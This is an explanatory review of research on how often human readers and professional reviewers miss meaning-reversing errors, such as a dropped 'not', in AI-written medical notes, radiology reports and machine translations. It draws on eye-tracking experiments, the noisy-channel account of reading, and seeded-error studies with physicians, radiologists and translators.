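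Asgari and colleagues used a more careful but demanding procedure. A typical note had about 29 sentences and its transcript about 110, and doctors earned £5 per note for checking all of them. The software did show them the closest matching sentences, which should make contradictions easier to see. Having two doctors also helps. If each independently found half of the negation errors, together they would find 75%, and the 56 they reported would mean that there were about 75. But an error that looks plausible to one doctor probably looks plausible to the other, so the pair would probably find fewer than 75%. Studies that plant errors can measure how many of them reviewers miss.

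In the Pali study, a translation that drops a "not" can match the human versions in every other word, so it may look close to them and never reach the panel. One of the researchers read 200 translations from below the cut-off and found three major errors of any type, or 1.5%. At that rate, the roughly 5,600 translations that the panel never saw would contain about 84 more, although the sample is so small that the number could plausibly be from about 30 to 240. The panel also caught only two-thirds of the major errors when its judgements were compared with the same researcher's.

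### Why rates do not transfer between tasks

These studies calculate error rates differently. Asgari and colleagues divide by all the sentences in the notes, Hossain and colleagues by the sentences that contain a negation, and Metzger and colleagues by the number of whole passages. The choice of denominator alone can change a rate a lot. In the Lithuanian test, 164 of the 1,000 sentences were negated, so an error rate of 11% for negated sentences is about 1.8% for all sentences.

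Even when error rates share a denominator, the language can affect them more than anything else. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft translation system on instructions that a children's hospital in Seattle had given to families. The researchers split the instructions into 148 sections, and professional translators judged whether each translated section had an error that could affect care. The system was a dedicated translation model, which the hospital had preferred to a large language model partly because of concerns about hallucinations.

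| Language | Machine translation: sections with such an error | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

These figures cover all errors that could affect care, including omitted instructions and mistranslated medical terms, so they don't show how often the meaning was reversed. But they show how wrong a hospital could be if it tested a system in Spanish and assumed it would work as well in Somali.

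The share of errors that are critical can also differ between two texts in the same language. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) covers AI translations of two works by Galen, an ancient Greek physician. Critical errors made up 5 of 170 errors (2.9%) in one work and 57 of 265 (21.5%) in the other, which was full of rare names for drugs and body parts.

Error rates also depend on the task. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, models repeated their original answer to 37–71% of negated questions, but the small models that translated Chinese lost the negation in less than 1% of sentences.

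An organisation that wants to know its own rate therefore has to check a sample of its documents against their sources and count reversals separately. The sample must be fairly large because the errors are rare. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen sentences and find no reversals, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), even if they missed nothing.

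## Reading experiments on overlooked words and reversed meanings

The error counts in the last section depend on people noticing errors, and even attentive readers overlook small words. Psychologists have measured how often this happens, mostly with students reading single sentences and with words like "the" and "to" rather than "not". Their experiments help explain why a reader might miss that a sentence's meaning has been reversed, but they don't show how often a doctor or a lawyer would miss it.

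### How often readers miss small words

In 2019, Adrian Staub's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tracked the eyes of 51 students as they read. Each of the 36 key sentences had four versions, and each student saw one version of each sentence. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews the experiment alongside related work.

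| Version | Example | Share of trials in which readers reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Amanda jumped off the swing | 3.1% |
| "The" repeated | Amanda jumped off the the swing | 45.8% |
| "The" omitted | Amanda jumped off swing | 67.5% |
| Noun repeated | Amanda jumped off the swing swing | 90.2% |

The students answered "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" after each key sentence and a question about the content after the other 72. They didn't know which question was coming, so they had to read for meaning while watching for errors. People who don't expect errors would probably miss more.

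Readers miss a repeated "the" partly because their eyes skip short words, but they often miss it even when they have looked at both copies. They looked directly at both in only 20% of trials. In those trials they noticed the repetition 66% of the time, compared with about 40% when they had looked at only one copy. About 90% of readers noticed a repeated noun, whether they looked at one copy or both. When "the" was missing, looking at the words on both sides of the gap raised detection only from 64% to 71%.

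Huang and Staub describe an experiment by Healy and Zangara in which people read sentences aloud. The readers left out one copy of a repeated "the" more than 30% of the time, but one copy of a repeated "one" less than 5% of the time. Both words have three letters, so length doesn't explain the difference.

Reading slowly does little by itself to help people notice these errors. In a follow-up, 17 children aged seven and eight read the same sentences slowly and often looked at both copies of "the". They reported an error in 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the" and in 17% of the correct ones, so they couldn't detect the repetition. Among adults, slower readers did slightly better on some kinds of error.

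People who are told to look for errors show a similar pattern. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* (2022) reports two eye-tracking experiments in which students proofread texts. The students found fewer errors in function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") than in content words, and fewer wrong words than misspellings. The second result is relevant to reversed sentences because all their words are spelled correctly. Students who spent longer on the text found more errors, but those with better reading comprehension did not.

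The study tested whether people are worse at proofreading their own writing than other people's. The first experiment found no such effect. In the second, students studied their own text until it was very familiar, and the effect was still weak and not statistically significant. These results give little reason to think that a reviewer will catch many more small-word errors than a document's author, at least among students.

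The closest laboratory equivalent to comparing an output with its source is a change-blindness test. A person reads a sentence, then a second one that is identical or differs by one word, and says whether they match. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* (Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen, 2023) cites such studies, in which readers noticed changes to full verbs more than changes to auxiliaries and articles. They also noticed a change more when the sentence emphasized the changed word. If readers notice changes to "not" only as much as changes to auxiliaries, a reviewer who has just read the source could still miss its removal. But "not" contributes far more to the meaning than "the" does, so readers may notice its removal more readily, as they do changes to full verbs.

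### Do words with more meaning get more attention?

Results from Brazilian Portuguese suggest that readers pay more attention to small words that carry more information. The language has four words for "the", which must agree with the noun in gender and number. In *The processing of the definite article in Brazilian Portuguese*, Vieira, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) had students read sentences with a repeated article, such as "as as luas" ("the the moons"). The students noticed 92% of the repeated articles and 97% of the repeated content words.

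The task may explain part of the difference from English. After every sentence, the Brazilian students had to say whether something was wrong, and half the sentences contained a repetition. In the American experiment, only a quarter of the sentences contained an error, and most sentences came with a comprehension question. The task probably can't explain all of the difference, because detection of repeated content words rose by only about 7 percentage points, while detection of repeated articles doubled.

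Vieira and colleagues think that English "the" is especially easy to overlook because it carries little meaning and interacts little with the rest of the sentence. If so, the 46% figure would be a poor estimate for "not". Readers may well notice the repetition in "The patient is not not allergic to penicillin" more often than they notice a repeated "the".

This reasoning applies only to words on the page. It suggests that a reviewer will usually see a "not" in the source, or one that a model has added to a summary. When a model has dropped the "not", the reviewer has no informative word to notice, and the remaining sentence is grammatical. Readers missed a third of the omissions of "the" even though each one made the sentence ungrammatical.

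### Errors that do not slow the reader down

Huang and Staub found that when readers missed a repeated "the", they showed no measurable difference in how long they looked at the word or how often they looked back, compared with when the same sentence was correct. When readers noticed the repetition, they slowed down. This suggests that readers who missed the error had not registered it and then dismissed it, since that should have caused some hesitation.

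*Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading* (Staub, McMurray and Wickett, 2024) extended the experiment to other function words. Vieira and colleagues give "of" and "on" as examples and report that readers noticed about two-thirds of both repetitions and omissions. Copeland and Payne (2026) report in *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* that readers missed slightly more errors when the word was easier to predict, and that faster readers missed more than slower ones. Once again, errors that readers missed did not disrupt their reading. Noticed repetitions slowed the first reading of the words, while noticed omissions mainly made people go back and reread.

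Readers also overlook transposed words. In sentences such as "The boy on sat the school bus", they missed the swap about 14% of the time, and on those trials their eye movements showed no significant disruption.

In the most recent experiment, reported in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026) gave 77 students sentences like "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles." The verb should be "is", but the nearby plural "magazines" makes "are" sound right. Readers reported a problem in 21.7% of the ungrammatical sentences and 8.5% of the correct ones. The median reader caught 3 of the 20 errors.

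Most of these students knew the rule. Near the end of the study, the researchers showed 28 of them one of the sentences on paper and asked whether it was grammatical. Twenty said no, and all 20 explained that the subject and verb didn't agree. Recognising an error when someone points to the sentence is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer would find it in a document.

Readers spent about 750 milliseconds longer on faulty sentences they rejected than on faulty sentences they accepted. They spent no longer overall on accepted faulty sentences than on accepted correct ones. They did slow down by roughly 20 milliseconds around the verb, which Staub and colleagues attribute to "are" being less predictable after a singular subject, not to the grammatical error.

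Huang and Staub point out that recordings of brain activity might show a response to an error even when eye movements aren't disrupted, and they call this an open question. But the lack of disruption still limits what an organisation can learn from watching its reviewers. Logging how long a reviewer spends on each sentence can reveal skimming, but not an error that the reviewer read at normal speed and accepted. The reviewer may also have felt no doubt to report.

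Readers' expectations also matter. In a second experiment, the researchers added 20 sentences with more obvious agreement errors, such as "the ships was used for commercial transport". Readers rejected 82% of these, and their rejection rate for the harder sentences rose to 35.5%. The researchers had predicted this rise because people who keep meeting errors become less inclined to assume that a sentence is fine. Similarly, people who review documents from a tool that is nearly always right meet few errors and may be more likely to accept those they see.

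### Inferring the intended message

The leading explanation is the noisy-channel account, developed by Edward Gibson and colleagues. People know that writers leave words out and that their own eyes slip, so they don't treat the printed words as a perfect record of what the writer meant. They combine the words with their expectations and settle on the most likely message. Huang and Staub describe this as Bayesian inference:

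P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

P(intended) is how likely the message was before the reader saw the sentence. P(seen | intended) is how likely that message was to result in the words the reader saw, given the ordinary mistakes people make in writing and reading. A reader will replace the printed sentence with a different one if that one is much more plausible and a common kind of slip could turn it into the printed sentence.

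Experiments support both parts of the account. Gibson and colleagues gave people the sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which literally says that the daughter was given to the candle. Many readers acted as if there were a "to" before "the daughter". They were much less willing to ignore the extra "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", although it is just as absurd. On this account, the difference arises because people drop words more often than they add them. Readers also took implausible sentences more literally when the experiment contained many others, because strange messages had become more likely.

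In a Hebrew experiment by Keshev and Meltzer-Asscher, readers made the reverse mistake. They seemed to see agreement errors in correct sentences when the correct reading required a very unusual sentence structure. Expectations can therefore lead readers to mark correct passages as wrong, as well as to miss errors. For example, a reviewer might "correct" an accurate sentence about an unusual patient.

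Here is how the account would apply to a missing "not". Suppose a leaflet should say "Do not take with alcohol", but the reader sees "Take with alcohol". The numbers are made up for illustration:

- Before reading, the reader thinks there is a 99% chance that the writer means to forbid alcohol and a 1% chance that the writer means to recommend it.
- If the writer means to forbid it, there is a 2% chance that the "not" has gone missing and the sentence reads as an instruction to take the medicine with alcohol.
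- If the writer means to recommend it, there is a 98% chance that the sentence appears as meant.

The prohibition gets a weight of 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 and the recommendation gets 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, so the probability of the prohibition is 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.0098), or about 67%. A reader who sees no "not" still thinks the writer probably meant to include one.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The table shows the probability that the reader assigns to the prohibition after reading the sentence without "not". The right-hand column is for a reader who trusts the text more and thinks that a "not" goes missing only once in a thousand times.

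| Probability of the prohibition before reading | After reading, if 2% of "nots" go missing | After reading, if 0.1% go missing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 9% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.1% |

If there is a 2% chance that a "not" is missing, a reader must have been more than 98% sure of the prohibition beforehand to still believe in it after reading the sentence. Readers are rarely that sure of an instruction in a medical record or a contract. A reader who trusts the text has even less reason to suspect an error, which is a problem if a model's fluent writing leads people to trust it.

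A reader can also arrive at the right meaning without noticing the error. The reader in the top row might think "that must be a misprint" and mark it. But if the correction happens automatically, as the eye-movement results suggest it can, the reader understands the prohibition, approves the leaflet and leaves the wrong instruction in it for patients who know less about the medicine. Experts may be more likely to do this than beginners because they have stronger expectations. We can't tell from the account how often readers will consciously notice what they correct.

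### Objections to the noisy-channel account

One objection is that people's answers to the questions are ambiguous. After the sentence about the candle, they had to say whether the daughter received something. Someone who said "yes" may have automatically read the sentence as if it contained "to", or may have noticed the error and guessed what the experimenter wanted. Huang and Staub acknowledge this but cite other experiments that asked no such questions and still found signs of inference during reading.

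The eye movements are harder to explain. In the original version of the account, readers perceive the actual words and then infer the intended ones. That should take time, but researchers have not measured any delay when readers miss an error. Huang and Staub suggest that readers make the inference as they fit each word into the sentence. Readers would still recognise words one at a time, but would sometimes hold two or more before deciding how they fit together. A reader holding both "on" and "sat" could then settle on "sat on" before anything seems wrong. This proposal fits the results, but it was devised to explain existing results and needs its own test.

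The account is also inconsistent with one result of the 2019 experiment, in which readers missed a repeated "the" more often than an omitted one. If people expect omissions more than additions, they should miss the omitted one more often. Staub's laboratory suggests that readers mistake both errors for their own misreading, assuming that they saw one "the" twice or skipped one that was there. This alone doesn't explain why they miss repetitions more often.

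Other researchers think readers process several words at once and lose track of their order. That could explain missed transpositions, but Huang and Staub argue that it can't easily explain why readers catch repeated nouns but miss repeated articles, or why they miss omissions. Mind-wandering probably causes some misses, but readers also overlook these errors in short single sentences read at a normal pace.

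### When the reversed sentence makes sense

Unlike "Take with alcohol," most of the inversions in the earlier sections don't sound odd. "Ibuprofen is safe for this patient" is true of most patients, and nothing in the sentence suggests a different message. The noisy-channel account predicts that readers will take such a sentence literally, without hesitating or seeing a reason to check the source. A reader who thought the two versions equally likely beforehand would be about 98% sure of the wrong one afterwards, as the bottom row of the table shows.

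One set of sentences in the 2026 experiment nearly tests whether readers notice a dropped word that reverses a meaning. The researchers removed "to" from sentences like "Tom tossed the ball to his dog", which left "Tom tossed the ball his dog". This is grammatical, but it says that Tom threw the dog to the ball. Readers rejected 70.3% of such sentences, more than three times their rate for the agreement errors. They usually noticed the change because the new meaning was absurd.

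Even so, they accepted about 30% of the absurd sentences. Readers lose that clue when both versions are plausible. "The hospital sent the specialist to the patient" and "The hospital sent the specialist the patient" differ by the same small word, and each describes something hospitals do. A reader without the source cannot tell which one is right, however carefully they read.

Readers can miss an inversion because the true meaning is obvious and they supply it without noticing the error, or because the false meaning is plausible and they believe it. The second does more damage because they then act on the false meaning. Readers probably catch an inversion most often when the sentence is strange enough to seem wrong but too hard to correct automatically.

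Readers should respond somewhat differently to an added "not". They were reluctant to ignore an extra "to", so they would probably read an extra "not" literally too. They would have a good chance of catching it if the result was absurd, such as "Do not keep out of reach of children", but not if it was plausible, such as "The patient does not smoke".

### "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored"

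People can also reverse a sentence's meaning when every word is in place. Most readers take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that doctors should take every head injury seriously. Its literal meaning is that we should ignore every head injury, however trivial, just as "No missile is too small to be banned" means that we should ban every missile, however small.

The psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich described this illusion in 1979, and researchers still disagree about its cause. Paape, Vasishth and von der Malsburg (2020), in *Quadruplex Negatio Invertit?*, compared two explanations in five experiments. The first is that the sentence overloads readers. It combines "no", "too", "trivial" and "ignored", which are all negative in some way, and readers may give up on the logic and choose a sensible meaning. The second is that "no X is too Y to Z" has become a fixed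 expression with a second meaning, much like an idiom, so readers aren't making a mistake. The results were compatible with some versions of both explanations and counted against others.

Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023), in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, tested a third explanation, the noisy-channel account, in which readers infer what the writer probably meant. As this account predicts, people in four experiments misread such sentences more often when the intended meaning was more plausible and when the slip that would produce the printed sentence was more likely. But the effect of plausibility doesn't rule out overload, since readers who give up on the logic would also fall back on what makes sense.

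If overload causes the illusion, a reviewer should be fairly safe with a single "not" and at risk mainly in sentences with several negative words, such as "The drug should not be withheld unless there is no sign of infection." If inference causes it, a reviewer with strong enough expectations can also misread a sentence with one "not" or none.

The head-injury sentence is also difficult to classify when counting errors. Rewriting it as "Doctors should take every head injury seriously" reverses its literal meaning but almost certainly keeps what the writer meant, while "Doctors should ignore all head injuries" keeps the literal meaning and gives dangerous advice. The sensible course is to ask the writer what they meant.

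### How people process "not"

Brain recordings provide more direct evidence about negation. The N400 is a brain response that is larger when a word fits its context poorly. In the 1983 experiment on which Ettinger based a test of BERT, the "not" in "A robin is not a tree" seemed to have no effect on the N400.

The brain can take "not" into account within about half a second if the context makes the negation natural. If it always processed negation late, readers would risk missing any "not" that they read quickly. People rarely say that a robin is not a tree, because nobody would think that it was. In 2008, Nieuwland and Kuperberg tested negations that someone might have a reason to use, such as a statement that scuba diving with proper equipment isn't very dangerous. The N400 was larger when the ending made these sentences false, as it was for affirmative sentences. When the negation had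 no obvious purpose, the N400 didn't differ in this way between true and false endings.

This is mildly encouraging for reviewers because many negations in clinical notes and contracts have an obvious purpose. A doctor writes "no fever" because a fever would be relevant, and a lawyer writes "must not disclose" because someone might want to. Readers of the source will probably take in most of these. Surprising negations may be riskier. Models may also be most likely to lose them, so models and their reviewers might miss the same ones.

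The N400 shows how well a word fits its context at one moment, not what the reader finally believes or remembers. A person's N400 can be unaffected by "not" even if they correctly answer that a robin is not a tree. The experiments also use sentences that contain "not", so they are better evidence of how people read a source than of whether they notice that a summary has lost a negation.

### No direct test of a missing "not"

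No published experiment appears to have measured how often readers notice that a single "not" has been removed from an otherwise natural sentence. The evidence comes from tests that differ from this in important ways.

| Evidence | What readers did | Main difference from a missing "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted "the" | Noticed 67.5% | The sentence is ungrammatical |
| Omitted "to", with an absurd result | Rejected 70.3% | The new meaning is obviously wrong |
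| Agreement errors | Rejected 21.7% | The error is visible, but the meaning doesn't change |
| Repeated articles in Portuguese | Noticed 92% | The extra word is on the page |
| The head-injury sentence | Mostly took it to mean the opposite | Every word is present, and several are negative |

The top two rows probably overstate how many inversions a reader without the source would notice, since each gives a clue that a plausible inversion lacks. A reader with the source could do much better, but could also read the summary first and then see in the source what the summary led them to expect. None of these experiments gave readers a source to check against.

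Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by taking sentences from real records, removing the "not" from some of them and varying how plausible the reversed version is. Half of the readers would also see the original record. The noisy-channel account predicts that readers without the record will miss nearly all of the plausible inversions. It makes no clear prediction for readers with the record, whose results would matter most for designing a review process.

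## Studies of reviewers checking text that contains known errors

Unlike the students in the reading experiments, a doctor checking an AI-written note can look at the patient's record. To find out how many errors such reviewers catch, researchers put errors into a text on purpose and count how many of these seeded errors the reviewers find.

No study appears to have tested reviewers on meaning-inverting errors alone in text written by a language model. The closest study used machine translations seeded with 13 errors, two of which reverse a meaning. The other studies cover errors in general, so applying their results to a missing "not" is an inference.

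### Seeding errors and counting false alarms

Seeding errors lets researchers know how many there are to find, whereas the total for natural errors depends on who counts them. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes, found that 28% to 97% of sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard the auditors applied.

Planting an error in a text without leaving other clues to it is difficult. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. Seventy-one attempts passed their checks, and most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. In their set of notes, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. Such repetition can also expose a reversal. If a researcher deletes the "not" from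 "not allergic to penicillin" but "no drug allergies" also appears under another heading, a reviewer can spot the contradiction without seeing the source.

A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who marks every sentence as wrong will find every error. One automatic checker that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 40% of the notes with a missing fact but also 32% of the complete notes, so a flag was only weak evidence that a fact was missing.

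The table shows three made-up reviewers who each check 2,000 sentences, ten of which have reversed meanings. The last column gives d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells errors from correct text, on which a reviewer who guesses scores 0. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

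| Reviewer | Reversed sentences found | Correct sentences marked wrong | Share of marks that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 100 (5%) | 7% | 2.5 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 1,194 (60%) | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 20 (1%) | 20% | 2.3 |

B finds the most errors but is the worst reviewer. A and C are about equally good at telling reversed sentences from correct ones, and differ mainly in how sure they need to be before they mark one. Even A's marks are wrong about 93% of the time, because reversed sentences are so rare. A colleague checking A's marks may soon stop taking them seriously.

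Some studies instead report accuracy, which alone doesn't show whether reviewers missed errors or raised false alarms. *MEDEC* (2024), for example, reports the accuracy of two doctors who judged whether each of 569 clinical notes contained a medical error. The doctors also had to write a correction, which helps to separate real finds from lucky guesses.

### Doctors answering patients' messages

In a simulation fairly close to ordinary work, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four.

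Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors, none of them as a lost or added "not".

| Error in the draft | Does it reverse a meaning? |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | No, though it could be dangerous if it produced the name of another medicine |
| Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | Only if the current guidance gives the opposite advice |
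| Failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Not in any one sentence, but the patient may wait when they need care at once |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug | No, it is a wrong diagnosis, though it could also delay urgent care |

The last two errors could be as harmful as a reversed instruction, but to catch them, a physician had to recognise an emergency in the patient's message, which is a different skill from noticing that a draft contradicts its source.

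At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least 20% of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in. These physicians would appear as active reviewers in a log of edits.

Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is mildly relevant to a dropped "not", which also leaves nothing on the page to notice. But a missing warning about a blood clot is very different from a missing word, and a comparison based on four drafts can't show much.

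In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% said its drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Neither summary gives the rate of unnecessary corrections to the 14 sound drafts. Since the physicians trusted the tool this much, their false-alarm rate was probably low, which would make them more like reviewer C than like people who can't recognise errors at all.

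### Radiologists proofreading reports

The radiologists in a 2024 study by Gertz and colleagues did far better. The researchers took 200 reports from one hospital and inserted 150 errors into 100 of them, according to *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Six radiologists then looked for the errors: two senior radiologists, two attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) and two residents (doctors in specialist training).

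The senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors on average, and the best found 94.7%. *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* (Hall, 2024) gives some of the results in more detail.

| Readers | All errors | X-ray reports | CT and MRI reports | Side confusion | Average time per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 89.3% | 86% | 92% | 91% | 51 seconds |
| Attending physicians | 80.0% | 78% | 81% | Not given | 43 seconds |
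| Residents | 80.0% | 77% | 82% | 89% | 67 seconds |

The errors were of five types: omission, insertion, spelling, side confusion and "other". Hall gives human detection rates only for side confusion, such as "left" for "right". For omissions, Hall reports only that GPT-4 did about as well as the senior radiologists and better than the attending physicians and residents.

An "omission" could be a missing measurement, an ordinary missing word, or a missing "no", which would turn "no fracture" into "fracture". Neither RSNA nor Hall defines the category or says how many omissions reversed a finding, so the 80–89% isn't a detection rate for dropped negations, even if the 150 errors included some. The overall figure also includes spelling mistakes, which a radiologist can find without thinking about the patient.

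Side confusion is the closest of the five types to a meaning-inverting error, because writing "left" for "right" swaps one correctly spelled word for another and leaves the sentence fluent. But the detection rates of about 90% may not carry over to a missing "not". A report often names the side more than once, for instance in its title and conclusion, so a reader may only have to notice that the two don't match.

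The high detection rate for side confusion also wasn't repeated in another study. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a similar test with 100 reports and 64 errors, in which two residents caught only 39% and 28% of the side confusions. There were few such errors, but even the upper ends of the confidence intervals, 64% and 54%, are well below the 89% that residents caught in the earlier study. Detection rates for the same type of error, checked by doctors at the same stage of training, can therefore differ by 50 percentage points or more.

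### Errors that hospitals had already corrected

Invented errors may be unusually easy or hard to find. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, avoided this by using errors that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had made in routine work and that the hospital's system showed had later been modified. Eight people read 200 reports, 100 of which contained errors, for a total of 120 errors. The table gives both readers' detection rates for each group and one false-alarm rate per group.

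| Readers | False alarms | All errors | Omissions | Additions | Semantic errors | Wrong location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 0% | 76%, 80% | 81%, 66% | 53%, 89% | 70%, 78% | 90%, 97% |
| Junior radiologists | 1% | 78%, 82% | 56%, 88% | 89%, 79% | 78%, 89% | 97%, 79% |
| Non-radiologists | 13% | 65%, 67% | 69%, 56% | 47%, 63% | 56%, 67% | 90%, 86% |
| Non-physicians | 17% | 46%, 30% | 31%, 6% | 32%, 32% | 41%, 56% | 72%, 24% |

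The non-physicians found the fewest errors and raised the most false alarms, so they missed errors because they couldn't tell which passages were wrong, not because they were cautious about flagging them. Hiring people without medical training to check such reports would leave most of the errors in and give radiologists the extra work of sorting out the false alarms.

Seniority made little difference among the radiologists, but the two senior radiologists differed a lot from each other. One found 53% of the additions and the other found 89%, though chance could explain part of the gap because there were only 19 additions.

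For two junior radiologists, errors that could change a report's meaning were no easier to find than other errors. The researchers classed an error as clinically significant if it could alter the report's meaning and so mislead a clinician. One radiologist found 78% of these errors and 77% of the others, while the second found 80% and 86%. The category is much broader than reversals, since a wrong measurement can also mislead a clinician.

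These detection rates are probably too high for meaning-inverting errors. Someone at the hospital had already noticed every error in the set, and the researchers excluded reports if confirming the error required another look at the scan. That rule would have excluded a report that said "fracture" instead of "no fracture" if nothing else in it revealed the mistake, so the most dangerous reversals are the most likely to be missing from the study.

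### Why the physicians missed so much more

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed about 67% of the faulty drafts, while the radiologists in Gertz and colleagues' study missed 11–20% of the errors. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

The instructions probably matter a lot. The radiologists only had to find errors, while the physicians were answering patients and also had to think about tone and what to advise. The studies also measured success differently. The radiologists had to detect an error, but the physicians had to correct it before sending the message. A physician who noticed an outdated sentence about vaccines but left it in because it seemed harmless would have counted as missing it.

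The kind of error explains less of the difference between the physicians and the radiologists than it might seem to. Although two of the errors shown to the physicians called for clinical judgement, which could make them harder to catch than a wrong side or a misspelling, at least 65% of the physicians also missed the typo in a medicine's name. Radiologists proofreading for spelling errors would presumably catch most such typos.

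Half of the reports the radiologists checked contained errors, compared with 22% of the drafts the physicians checked. In the reading experiments, people rejected more faulty sentences when the researchers added obvious errors to the set, so the higher share of faulty reports may have kept the radiologists alert. In everyday use, the share of faulty documents may be far below 22%, which could make reviewers less alert than the physicians were.

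Access to the source doesn't seem to explain the gap. The physicians had each patient's message, including the signs of a blood clot, and still did worse. Having the source only helps if reviewers compare it with the draft. The radiologists' ultimate source was the scan, and neither RSNA nor Hall mentions that they could look at it. They may have found most errors from the report alone, by noticing misspellings and contradictions.

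Gertz and colleagues warned that the radiologists may have read more carefully because they knew someone was watching. The physicians' situation is more like everyday review, in which a busy person who mostly trusts the tool approves its text to get on with another task. For such a reviewer, a miss rate near two thirds is a more realistic guess than one near 15%, but 20 physicians and four errors are weak evidence for any estimate.

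### What translators leave in

Translators who correct machine translations, a job called post-editing, always have the source text, and checking the translation against it is a large part of their work. They should therefore be more likely than other reviewers to catch a sentence whose meaning has been reversed.

Picinini and Ueffing (2017), in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, studied errors that a post-editor left in eBay product descriptions machine-translated from English into Portuguese. A second expert corrected the post-edited text, and the researchers counted the places where the first post-editor had accepted a wrong machine translation. They found 270 such errors in 14,986 words, or about 18 per 1,000. By their rule of thumb, a good translation has no more than two errors per 1,000 words.

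Mistranslations (56) and words translated in the wrong sense (54) were the most common types of error, while only 13 errors were in spelling or grammar. The researchers don't say how many errors of each type the machine had made, so these counts can't show whether the post-editor was better at fixing bad grammar than wrong meanings. The machine may have made few spelling and grammar errors to begin with.

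The study had no error category for negation, but Picinini and Ueffing say that one error "actually reversed the meaning". The English described saving consumers money "by reducing the operating costs". The Portuguese dropped the "by", so saving money seemed to reduce the costs. This swaps cause and effect but doesn't negate anything in the source. The study covers one post-editor and an older kind of translation system, so it shows that a professional can leave many errors in, but not how often professionals do.

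Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, ran a larger and better controlled trial with 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch, with the source text in the next column. The others helped prepare the highlights or judged the results. The researchers had added 13 serious errors to the translations, such as wrong numbers and acronyms.

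This study provides the most direct evidence available because two of its errors reverse a meaning. One turned "No significant differences were found" into a statement that significant differences were found, and the other inverted the polarity of a verb. Six translators worked without highlights, and three groups of six saw possible errors highlighted. The highlights were based on changes made by earlier translators, the translation model's uncertainty, or a program trained to find errors.

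| Highlights | Corrected the missing negation | Corrected the inverted verb | Average for all 13 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 44% |
| Earlier translators' changes | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 63% |
| Model's uncertainty | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 60% |
| Error-finding program | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 60% |
| All translators | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 57% |

More than half of these professionals did not restore the missing negation, although the correct English sentence was beside the text. "Significant differences were found" is plausible in a medical abstract. The reading experiments suggested that readers without a source would accept a plausible reversal, and many of these professionals accepted one even with the source.

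Translators corrected the inverted verb more often than the missing negation, perhaps because the wrong word was on the page, whereas the missing negation left nothing to notice. With only one sentence of each kind, the difference could equally come from the sentences themselves. Overall, the translators corrected the two reversals 58% of the time, almost exactly the average for all 13 errors. There is no sign here that reversals stand out to reviewers because they are serious, or that they are unusually hard to catch. Other errors were also hard to catch. Without highlights, for example, all six translators missed three of the four wrong acronyms, and five missed the fourth.

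Highlights didn't help translators correct the missing negation. Both automatic methods marked the error in both languages, yet only 5 of the 12 translators who saw those highlights corrected it, compared with 3 of the 6 who saw none. A highlight can only mark words that are present, so it can draw attention to "significant differences" without showing that a "no" is missing. Many highlights were also false alarms. Translators complained that they "often weren't actual mistakes", and some said they ended up ignoring the highlights.

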